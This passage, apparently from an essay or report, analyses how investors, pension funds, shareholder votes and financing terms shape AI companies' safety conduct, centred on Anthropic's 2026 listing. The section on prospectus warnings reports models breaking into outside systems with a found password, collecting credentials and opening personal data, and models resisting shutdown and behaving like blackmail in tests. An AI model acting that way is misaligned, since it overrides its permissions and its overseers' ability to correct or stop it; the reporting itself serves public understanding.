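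Anthropic had a similar director until 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy. Among commercial investors, the best exception is Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI, though Microsoft bypassed it.

The pattern also leaves out limits that founders place on themselves. Anthropic's founders gave the Trust a majority of the board, and the board could remove any of them from management. But they kept a way to overrule the Trust with the employees' help.

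Other founders who left OpenAI chose simpler structures. Fried and Reiter note that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati set up guardians who could override investors. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly lets her outvote the rest of its board, which protects her control whether or not she uses it for safety.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is harder to classify. It began in June 2024 with a promise to build only a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to sell no products until it had done so. The founders said this would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia put in $1 billion that September, and the company raised about $2 billion more in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion.

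These investors agreed to wait years for any revenue, a bigger concession than a cap on returns that might never apply. But the founders planned this wait, and no public document obliges them to keep to it. In November 2025 Sutskever said in an interview that he might release AI gradually after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. It isn't known whether the investors could object to that change. They might not want to, since it would bring them revenue sooner.

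## What pension funds and public shareholders ask about AI risk

The pension funds and university endowments that invest in venture funds also buy shares in the companies those funds back once they go public. They expect to pay pensions and scholarships for decades, so they have more reason than a ten-year venture fund to worry about harm that takes a long time to appear. But they have mostly asked AI companies about their own rights and returns, and they can seldom make the companies answer.

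### Before a limited partner commits its money

A limited partner has the most influence before it signs. At that stage it sends the venture firm a questionnaire, such as PRI's, which covers topics like the firm's responsible investment policy and how it reports to investors. A firm can answer these questions well without ever having rejected a deal. A pension fund worried about AI would learn more by asking which deal the committee last rejected because of harm to outsiders, who tests AI products before the committee votes, and what serious incidents portfolio companies have had in the past two years.

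How hard a pension fund can press a venture firm about AI risk depends on how much the firm needs its money. The most successful firms attract more money than they will take, so an investor that asks awkward questions can lose its place. Most other firms have to work harder to raise money, especially since new commitments fell in 2025.

A limited partner can also negotiate a side letter that excuses it from certain investments. Tobacco and weapons are traditional exclusions, and it could add companion chatbots for children. This keeps its own money out of such companies but barely affects their funding. Suppose a fund wants to put $10 million into a start-up, and a limited partner that supplies a tenth of the fund opts out. The other investors cover the missing $1 million. To keep the fund from investing at all, the limited partner would need the exclusion in the partnership agreement, which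 binds the whole fund.

### After the money is committed

Once a limited partner has signed, it must pay whenever the general partners call for money, which they can do for years. If it refuses, the partnership agreement usually lets the fund take a large part of its stake. Removing the general partners normally takes a large majority of the investors, except in cases such as fraud. A limited partner can sell its interest to another investor, but the fund keeps the money and the buyer might not ask any questions. A limited partner that helps run the fund can also lose its limited liability, which gives it a legal reason to stay out of individual deals.

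Once pension funds have committed their money, they are left with publicity and the choice of whether to invest in the manager's next fund. A case from outside AI shows how little a manager's promise protects them at that point. In September 2024 Thomas DiNapoli, who runs New York State's pension fund, wrote to the private equity firm KSL Capital Partners, which had promised the fund that it would stay neutral while staff at a hotel it owned in Honolulu decided whether to join a union. His letter accused the hotel of urging them to vote no. New York Focus' *New York Comptroller Tom DiNapoli Warns Private Equity Against Union Busting* (2025) quotes his spokesman as saying that the office does "a lot of engagement" it doesn't publicise, so limited partners probably press fund managers more often than outsiders can see.

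In *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026), Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, describes a plan to press companies more on climate and human rights, both directly and through the outside managers who invest the city's pension money. He had just asked Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments, for an independent human rights inquiry.

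Some limited partners also have a lot to lose from an AI slowdown. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic's listing, so a trustee who thinks the technology is dangerous may also find that it is the portfolio's best investment.

### Shareholder resolutions on AI

Owners of listed shares can ask more formally, by putting a proposal to the annual meeting. US rules allow this for anyone who has held $25,000 of a company's voting shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years. The board can usually ignore the result of the vote. Companies may keep proposals about their ordinary business off the ballot, and that often includes decisions about products, so shareholders who file AI proposals mostly ask for a report.

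A few of these requests have done fairly well. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft backed a report on AI and misinformation, and a year later about 36% backed one on where its training data comes from. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a report on its use of AI. None of these proposals passed, and in 2025 shareholders also voted down the AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

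Outside shareholders can't pass a proposal at Meta or Alphabet if the founders oppose it. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, and Google's two founders together have just over half of Alphabet's votes. A proposal that gets 15% of the vote at Meta therefore has the support of about 38% of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control. That level of support can embarrass a board, but only if someone calculates it.

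At Microsoft and Amazon, where each share has one vote, proposals fail because the big fund managers oppose them. BlackRock, the largest, backed about 4% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024, and Vanguard backed none in the US. Both said many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did.

It also became easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that in most of the coming year's disputes they would no longer advise whether a company could exclude a proposal. A company could largely decide for itself, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to sue.

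Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which manages about $2 trillion, is among the few very large owners with a published position on AI. Since 2023 it has asked boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, to be open about how the systems work, and to manage the risks, including those to people and society. It announces its votes five days before each meeting. In late 2025 it supported a proposal that Microsoft report on the risks of doing business in countries with serious human rights problems, and opposed Satya Nadella's re-election as chair. It owned a little over 1% of Microsoft and lost both votes. Still, when an owner of that size announces its vote in advance, other investors have a reason to read the proposal.

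### The letters about Anthropic's listing

In May 2026, New York City Comptroller Levine, New York State Comptroller DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, the head of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, wrote to SpaceX before its listing. SpaceX builds rockets and competes with Anthropic in AI. Their three funds had combined assets of more than $1 trillion, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). A Reuters report in the Miami Herald lists their objections, all of which concern shareholders' rights: Elon Musk's control of the votes, his veto over his own removal, and a rule sending shareholders' claims to private arbitration.

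Levine's letter to Anthropic in October went further. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that he cited growing concerns about safety and security. He wanted the company, before it sold shares, to answer its own concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. But his argument to investors was again financial. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *New York City Comptroller Levine writes to Anthropic's chief executive* (2026), he warned that a catastrophe after the listing could badly damage the share price.

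A pension fund has a financial reason to want AI companies to be careful, because it owns a little of everything. Suppose a fund with $330 billion, the amount Levine oversees, has $1 billion in Anthropic. Suppose also that skipping a safety measure would raise Anthropic's value by 10%, earning the fund $100 million, but would add half a percentage point to the chance of an accident that takes 20% off the rest of the portfolio. That is an expected loss of about $330 million, so the fund should want the safety measure, even though a shareholder who owned only Anthropic would not. The probabilities are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but the fund can reach this conclusion from its own financial interest alone.

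Levine had little leverage. The city's private holdings in Anthropic were worth less than $10 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *New York City comptroller urges Anthropic to pause its IPO*, which cites CNBC. That is about 0.003% of the pension money. Anthropic did start talking to him, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). On October 15 it also announced METR's employee-level access, but this can't be credited to Levine because Anthropic had promised outside evaluators in September. By November 2, Levine had issued a second warning, this time also about shareholders' rights, according to Al Bayan's *New York's comptroller warns of weakened shareholder rights in Anthropic's offering* (2026).

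SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale. On November 10 it published a letter urging buyers to be cautious. The sale went ahead nine days later.

After the listing, the debate turned to stock indexes. Many pension savers hold index funds, which must buy whatever the index includes. Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026) reports that financial officials from five states asked index providers in December to hold off adding Anthropic that month, citing the risk to investors. If a third of Levine's $330 billion were in index funds and Anthropic eventually made up 1% of the index, the city would own $1.1 billion of Anthropic. That is more than a hundred times its earlier stake, and no committee would have voted on the purchase.

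### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risk factors runs to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum, the next longest in the comparison, and 15,600 for Meta. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

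Pension funds and public shareholders ask very little about existential risk. In the sentence that newspapers quoted most, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence includes no estimate of how likely that outcome is, so a buyer can't use it to adjust a price.

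Some of the other warnings are more specific:

- Four of Anthropic's models got into real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.
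- Anthropic's models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail in testing, and have tried to resist being shut down.
- The models are getting harder to monitor, and their abilities may improve faster than the company can develop safety measures.
- A serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic too.

Anthropic describes nearly all of these as dangers to its business, as SEC rules require. Those rules cover what makes a company's shares risky to own, so they don't require it to disclose harms that never affect shareholders.

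Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the risks to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI harms and risks that he keeps with Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow. His other examples are less fair to Anthropic, because they include people in the Netherlands whom a government algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI's systems, and neither case involved Anthropic's products.

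Anthropic already has a reporting duty that could be expanded into such a statement. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its public purpose and the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's reports describe effort, not results. The law doesn't require an outside audit, or that the company share the report with anyone but shareholders.

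### What the buyers weighed

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the range it had given, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It sold 980 million shares, about 5% of the company, for $81.3 billion (Direct Message News, 2026, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*). The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. By November 28, the company's value was closer to $1 trillion, down from $1.76 trillion on the first day, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Nobody can tell from the price alone whether worries about safety contributed to the fall.

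In September, after Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, Peck (2026) asked people in the markets whether this bothered them (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said it did not, and that whether a company ends civilization "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on revenue. On this view, the danger if anything helps AI companies, because businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

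The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute the other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, was far more worried about an operational or security failure. He compared such a failure with CrowdStrike's faulty security update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

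CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks, so Malek has a point. But they had recovered by early 2025, and customers lost the most in this accident, which investors take as their model. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, most of it uninsured, and shareholders who held on paid for little of that.

Peck spoke to a handful of people, and analysts who talk to reporters may not speak for the funds that bought the shares. Some analysts did discuss loss of control. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella interviewed Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook about models going rogue and opposition to data centres. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) included governance in a scorecard drawn up before the filing. It gave Anthropic 8.0, but the score could range from 5.5 to 8.5 depending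 on matters such as the founders' control and the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Here the Trust, a safety body, affects the price mainly by creating uncertainty for shareholders.

Investors can penalize a company for being cautious. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit with the public benefit might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a stronger product first, analysts might call Anthropic slow and "too safe". The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders couldn't have stopped the six-week delay that Dario Amodei announced eleven days after trading began. That majority would also let the founders rush when shareholders wanted them to wait.

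### Whether disclosure puts a price on safety

The case for disclosure is that buyers who read about a company's risks pay less for its shares, so a company that wants a better price has to become safer. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this openness was one of the great things about US capital markets. The State of AI, a small website, adds that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal liability, whereas Anthropic's earlier warnings about extinction had no downside for it and even helped its brand.

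If buyers had taken 5% off the share price for safety risks, Anthropic would have raised about $4 billion less, only half the revenue it might forgo in the 90-day delay worked out earlier. But the discount would also have applied to the shares that founders, employees and early investors kept. Across the whole company it would have come to $75 billion, giving those shareholders a strong reason to remove whatever was causing it.

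Buyers discount a share only for harm that falls on the company in particular. For example, an Anthropic share might pay $150 in ten years, and a government bond at the same price might pay $120. A 10% chance of human extinction before then, the extreme case, would lower the expected payments to $135 and $108. The share's expected payment would still be 25% higher than the bond's, so the investor would have no reason to switch. A 10% chance of an accident that ruined only Anthropic would also cut the share's expected payment to $135 but leave the bond's at $120, and some buyers would then prefer the bond. Sarma's "no" may be callous, but it is correct about relative prices.

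Legal liability has a similar gap. Buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves out or misstates something important, and their damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price. If Anthropic had hidden a danger it knew about, and the shares fell to $50 when the news came out, buyers could claim up to about $32 billion, which gives the company a strong reason to be honest. But if it had described the danger first, they could claim little or nothing, however many other people were hurt. Anthropic can therefore limit this liability by describing a danger without reducing it, so the length of its risk section partly reflects good legal work.

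Index funds weaken the mechanism further because they buy at whatever price others set. The difficulty of assessing the technology also weakens it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes how hard it is for public investors to gauge the technology's promise and dangers, and METR needed unpublished data to question just one of Anthropic's judgments.

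A prospectus is public, so people who will never buy a share can use it. According to Direct Message News, Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the warning about existential risks in Anthropic's prospectus when she called on the SEC to protect investors and on Congress to put safeguards on advanced AI. Voters, journalists and regulators can't sue over what Anthropic wrote, but they now have the company's own account of four models breaking into other people's systems, and Anthropic could have to pay its shareholders if that account is wrong.

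## Whether investors can change what AI companies build

Investors can try to influence a company by refusing to buy its shares or selling them (exit), by using their rights as shareholders (voice), or by offering cheap financing in return for safer conduct. Most research on these methods concerns polluting companies. It suggests that exit achieves little unless most investors take part. Voice and cheap financing can achieve more, but only under conditions that the largest AI companies mostly don't meet.

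### Refusing to invest

When some investors sell a company's shares, the price has to fall until others buy them. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, the yearly return its investors expect, because the company must give up more of itself to raise the same sum. If the cost rises enough, the company drops some of its projects. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how far it rises. Their approximate formula is:

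*increase = P × D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)*

*P* is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe government debt. *D* is the shunned companies' fraction of the market's value, and *γ* is the fraction of all invested wealth held by the people who shun them. *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of the shunned companies and those of the rest. If the two groups of shares rise and fall together, buyers hardly care which they hold, so a tiny discount is enough for them to take the shunned ones.

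In an earlier presentation, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) put *P* at 6%, *D* at 27%, *γ* at 2% and *ρ* at 0.93, using US shares and funds. The required return rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, so a company whose investors expected 8% a year would now have to offer 8.0044%. If a third of all wealth shunned the same companies, the increase would be about 10.6 basis points. They estimate that socially responsible investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined an index of socially responsible US firms, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

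Berk and van Binsbergen point out that when principled investors sell their shares, the shares go to people who care less, so the company probably faces less pressure afterwards. Investors who sell usually hope for the opposite, that losing its more principled owners will affect the company.

Two of the inputs fit AI badly. AI companies' shares are more volatile than the market and follow it less closely, so other shares are a poorer substitute for them. The full formula also multiplies the result by the square of the ratio between the shunned shares' volatility and the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen could leave this factor out because their two groups were about equally volatile.

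### A $100 billion round without a tenth of the capital

Suppose an AI developer worth $1.5 trillion wants to raise $100 billion, and investors who own a tenth of all capital refuse to hold any AI developer. Assume that AI developers make up 10% of the market, their shares are twice as volatile as the market, and their correlation with other shares is 0.7. The full formula gives an increase of about 14 basis points.

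A share price falls by roughly this increase multiplied by the average number of years that investors wait for their money. That might be 30 years for a fast-growing company, so the price would fall by about 4%. The developer would have to sell 6.9% of itself instead of 6.7% to raise the same amount, and the extra shares would be worth about $4 billion. Existing shareholders would lose about $56 billion on paper. Founders and staff would therefore have a reason to win back the missing investors, but only if those investors had said what would bring them back.

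Whether the developer still raises the full $100 billion depends on demand from other investors. A week before Anthropic's listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reported orders for about six times the shares on offer. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order, so the middle row of the table assumes that three quarters of such orders are padding.

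| Real demand at the asking price | After a tenth withdraws | What the developer raises |
|---|---|---|
| $600bn | $540bn | $100bn |
| $150bn | $135bn | $100bn |
| $100bn | $90bn | $90bn, or $100bn at a lower price |

Even in the last row, the missing $10 billion equals about seven weeks of the payments Anthropic must make within a year. But if the owners of half of all capital refused to invest, the price would fall by roughly a third under the same assumptions.

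### How much money was on offer in 2026

AI companies' need for capital looks like an opportunity for investors to influence them. Anthropic's spending commitments are about six times its cash and available credit. Unless its revenue keeps growing fast, it will have to raise more money from investors and lenders, who could ask for concessions each time.

In 2026, though, plenty of investors put in money without asking for anything on safety. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single private round, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It ended up selling more shares at a higher price. An unnamed early investor quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) put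 demand at ten times the available shares, though an early investor has an interest in talking up the sale. The shares rose on their first day of trading, so buyers would evidently have paid more, and Anthropic could have lost a tenth of its buyers without cutting its price.

The seven technology companies that bought another $26 billion of shares had agreed to do so only if the public sale went through (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026)). A boycott large enough to stop the public sale would therefore have cost Anthropic both sums, $107 billion in all. Because investors ordered six times as many shares as were on offer, those behind more than five-sixths of the orders would have had to stay away.

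AI companies can also borrow. In June 2026 a group that included the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set out to raise about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing. On the same day, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, repeated his call for governments to be able to block AI systems too dangerous to build (Tech Times, *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal*, 2026). Lenders have more reason than shareholders to fear a disaster, because they earn only interest if the company succeeds. But a lender whose loan pays for chips may be able to take the chips and rent them to someone else.

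Google and Meta depend much less on outside investors. Alphabet has advertising profits, and Meta made an operating profit of about $69 billion in 2024, although it also sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 as its spending on data centres grew. A boycott would therefore hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than their richest rivals. Investors worried about safety would be withholding money from Anthropic, the company that experts gave the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index.

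The fall in Anthropic's shares soon after its listing suggests that money for AI companies could become scarce quickly. Refusing to invest would have the most effect in such a slump, but investors would then be leaving careful and careless companies alike.

### What expensive money does to a company

Raising a company's cost of capital can also make it behave worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' greenhouse gas emissions change with their cost of capital. They used data on more than 3,000 large companies from 2002 to 2020, according to their summary for PRI. They sorted the companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue, and the average company in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the average in the cleanest.

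In a 2023 draft, Hartzmark and Shue found that when financing became more expensive, the dirtiest companies polluted more per dollar of revenue, while the cleanest hardly changed. Because a company's emissions might rise for reasons of its own, they also looked at shocks to the rest of its industry, which raise its financing costs but don't result from its decisions. The pattern held and was strongest among companies with a lot of debt. Cleaner production costs money now and pays off later, so a company short of cash puts it off.

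Safety work at an AI company also costs money now and saves money later. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on better monitoring that will save it $3 billion in six years. At a 10% cost of capital, that saving is worth $1.7 billion today, so the developer goes ahead. At 25%, it is worth less than $0.8 billion, so the developer drops the project.

Cheap money doesn't guarantee the opposite. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development in February 2026, the month in which it raised $30 billion.

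The finding on pollution assumes that investors want companies to become cleaner while producing as much as before. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a higher cost of capital is not counterproductive for someone who wants the industry to shrink. In AI, an investor who thinks the danger comes from careless companies should worry about cutting their funding. But an investor who thinks it comes from how fast the most capable models are improving may welcome anything that leaves less money for computing, even if each company then spends a smaller share on safety.

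The 2023 draft also cites a study of managers' calls with investors, which found that polluting companies' perceived cost of capital rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to that of clean companies between 2016 and 2021. That is almost 600 times the figure Berk and van Binsbergen calculated. Managers may be wrong about what investors want, but they will still cut projects if they believe capital has become more expensive. Economists haven't settled how much exit costs a company, and its effect on the company's conduct is uncertain whichever figure is right.

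### Votes and influence

Voting looks much better than exit in theory. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where companies can cause harm and some investors care about it. If most investors care even slightly, voting produces the best outcome for society, while exit does so only if everyone cares a lot. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voting, but neither generally produces the best outcome.

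An expensive precaution costs a small shareholder almost nothing. Suppose a precaution would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm to other people. Someone who owns a millionth of the company loses $1,000 if the precaution passes, while society gains $2 billion. She will vote for it if she gives society's gain even a millionth of the weight she gives her own money. Anthropic's founders each own about 1.4% of the company, so each would lose $14 million from a precaution this expensive and would have to care 14,000 times as much about society's gain to vote the same way. They have promised to give most of their shares away, which should make the loss matter less to them.

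When principled investors sell their shares, the price falls and selfish investors buy more. As a result, if a tenth of investors leave, fewer than a tenth of companies clean up, as Broccardo and colleagues explain in a 2020 summary. Voting avoids this problem.

The same summary describes two situations where shareholder voice fails, and they cover most of the AI industry: one person or group controls the votes, as at Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic, or the company is still private, as OpenAI is. Microsoft and Amazon are the main exceptions, and they own large parts of OpenAI and Anthropic. A shareholder proposal that won a majority at Microsoft might therefore influence OpenAI indirectly, but the big fund managers have so far opposed most such proposals.

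Shareholders also need to know which choice is safer when they vote. They can compare two factories by their emissions, but much of the evidence on an AI model's safety is unpublished. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a specialised fund could study each question and vote for customers who chose it for that purpose. Such a fund would need AI experts, and its votes would still change nothing at a company that its founders control.

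Investors can also influence companies without using formal powers. In a comment on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), an online forum post, one reader argues that informal power deserves more study than formal power, because Microsoft had no vote on Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 but helped reverse it. Another investor could threaten to withhold its next payment or warn other funds about a company. So far, the clearest uses of informal power have served commercial aims.

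### Cheaper money for safer work

An investor can pay a company to be careful. *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) models a company that can produce in a clean or a dirty way. Both ways earn the same income, but the clean way costs more to set up. Ordinary investors care only about their return and will fund either one.

Suppose a developer can build a product quickly for $10 billion or carefully for $12 billion, and expects it to bring in $15 billion either way. The quick version does $8 billion of expected harm and the careful version $1 billion. Ordinary investors prefer the quick version because it earns a profit of $5 billion instead of $3 billion. Society would be better off with the careful version, which produces a net gain of $2 billion after subtracting the harm, compared with a net loss of $3 billion for the quick one.

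A fund with what Oehmke and Opp call a narrow mandate objects only to harm done by companies it owns, so it will stay out. The developer then takes money from ordinary investors and builds quickly, and the fund has not reduced the harm. Under what they call an impact mandate, the fund also counts the harm that would happen without it. It would compare the $8 billion of harm from building quickly with the $1 billion from building carefully, and offer to cover the $2 billion of profit the developer gives up by being careful. The fund loses that money, so it makes the offer only if it values avoiding a dollar of harm to other people at about 29 cents or more.

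A fund that wants a company to develop AI more carefully could buy the company's bond for more than it is worth, with a clause that requires the careful method. It could also pay a premium for voting shares while ordinary investors buy non-voting ones. Oehmke and Opp think voting shares work better when a contract can't specify the method, which is usually the case in AI because nobody has a reliable measure of how careful a developer is.

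Their model's assumption that ordinary money is plentiful fits AI, but its assumption that the careful version earns as much as the quick one fits less well. A developer that launches three months late may lose customers to a rival, and the fund then has to pay for the lost sales as well as the testing. If the rival's product also does harm, the fund prevents less harm for its money. If $5 billion of the $7 billion in prevented harm reappeared at a competitor, the fund would be paying $2 billion to prevent $2 billion of harm.

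An investor who paid 10% over the market price for $10 billion of Anthropic's shares would give the company an extra $1 billion, an eighth of the revenue it might lose by delaying a model for 90 days. That could pay for a good deal of outside testing, but it wouldn't cover a long delay.

Few investors are free to lose money on purpose. Oehmke and Opp note that each investor would rather have someone else pay to reduce the harm, which is a reason for state-owned funds to do it. Some people also invest this way because they feel good about doing their part. In AI, the closest thing to a fund that gives up returns to reduce harm is probably the OpenAI Foundation, but it got its power over the company as the original owner, without paying a premium.

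Berk and van Binsbergen argue that turning down a profitable project rarely stops it, because someone else funds it. Investors change more by funding worthwhile projects that would lose money, since these otherwise wouldn't happen. By this reasoning, an investor interested in AI safety would do more by funding independent testing organisations and tools for inspecting models than by buying another share of a popular developer.

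### Acting together

If no investor is big enough alone, several could agree on a common condition. Investors in the same funding round routinely negotiate joint terms. Rival funds take a greater legal risk if they agree not to finance any developer that refuses a certain test. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and anyone injured by one can sue for three times the loss.

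An agreement among investors to slow AI would invite the accusation that they were limiting what competing companies produce. In the closest precedent, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that the fund managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output in the name of the climate. The firms denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. By then an alliance of fund managers committed to cutting emissions had suspended its activities, shortly after BlackRock left.

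AI companies already face such a suit. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of all US subscribers. They argue that subscriptions would be worth less under a joint slowdown than under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

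The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint consists of allegations, and the evidence Huamani describes is public. Four executives can agree with an essay without promising each other anything. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show an agreement between the companies, such as each one slowing down on the understanding that the others would too.

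That distinction matters for an investor with shares in several developers. Asking each of them separately to test its models is an ordinary use of an owner's rights, but an investor that gets a promise from one developer by assuring it that the others have promised too starts to look like the go-between in a cartel. Microsoft, which owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and competes with them, would have to be especially careful.

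Governments can reduce the legal risk of cooperation. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between AI companies, or at least to allow them. Britain's competition authority published guidance in 2023 on how companies can work together on environmental goals without breaking the law, but it doesn't cover AI safety. US courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together, so investors can jointly ask for a law requiring safety tests with little legal risk. Jointly refusing to fund developers that skip the tests could lead to a lawsuit.

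### What safety-minded early investors achieved

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, was also an early investor in DeepMind. He has described his AI investments as a way to stay close to the research and argue for safety from the inside, but he told Semafor in 2023 that he thought this approach had failed. His view carries some weight because investors rarely admit that a successful investment didn't achieve what they wanted. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 also shows a limit on this kind of influence, since investors who are bought out lose their rights as shareholders.

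Early investors may nonetheless have helped Anthropic's safety work by funding the company. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has paid for much of the research on AI safety, joined Tallinn in Anthropic's first round. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of the money for the next one, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT made investors eager to fund AI. Without these backers, Anthropic would probably have grown more slowly or taken money from people less interested in its mission. Its safety framework, the first of its kind, might have come later or not at all.

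But Anthropic is also one of the strongest competitors in the race that its backers feared. Nobody can observe what the industry would look like without it, so it is unclear whether its early investors made AI development safer or just faster. Their experience suggests that timing matters. A single investor supplied 86% of the money in the 2022 round, while supplying the same share of the 2026 listing would have taken about $93 billion.

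### Investors as a neglected influence

The case for optimism is that AI companies depend on outside money. Developers with commitments in the hundreds of billions of dollars have to keep their funders happy, and OpenAI restructured in time to meet SoftBank's condition for investing the full amount. If a funding condition can help change who owns a company and what its investors may earn, investors should also be able to set conditions about testing models.

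Few investors seem to have tried to change what AI companies build. In the public record, they have tied payments to revenue, a new corporate structure and a stock market listing, but hardly ever to a safety test. The absence of results so far is therefore weak evidence that investors lack power. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* treats the question as open for a similar reason, and expects the answer to differ by company, type of decision and how much time investors have.

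The comparison with SoftBank is imperfect because OpenAI's managers also wanted the restructuring. A condition that managers dislike would be a harder test of an investor's influence, particularly if another investor offered the same money without it. The investor would need to supply something rare, as Bankman-Fried's companies did in 2022 or as a supplier of scarce chips might now.

### Investors as a push towards speed

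A more pessimistic view is that investors do have influence and mostly use it to make companies go faster. Microsoft's revenue target for OpenAI and the removal of OpenAI's cap on investor returns both fit this view. Managers who will soon need more money can feel this pressure even without a hostile shareholder, because they know which results investors like to see.

Customers can add to the pressure. In September 2026, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down had worried some start-ups that use their models. The effect on the planned share sales was unclear at the time. Anthropic's sale then broke the record, so its pledge evidently didn't scare investors away, though they may not have believed it.

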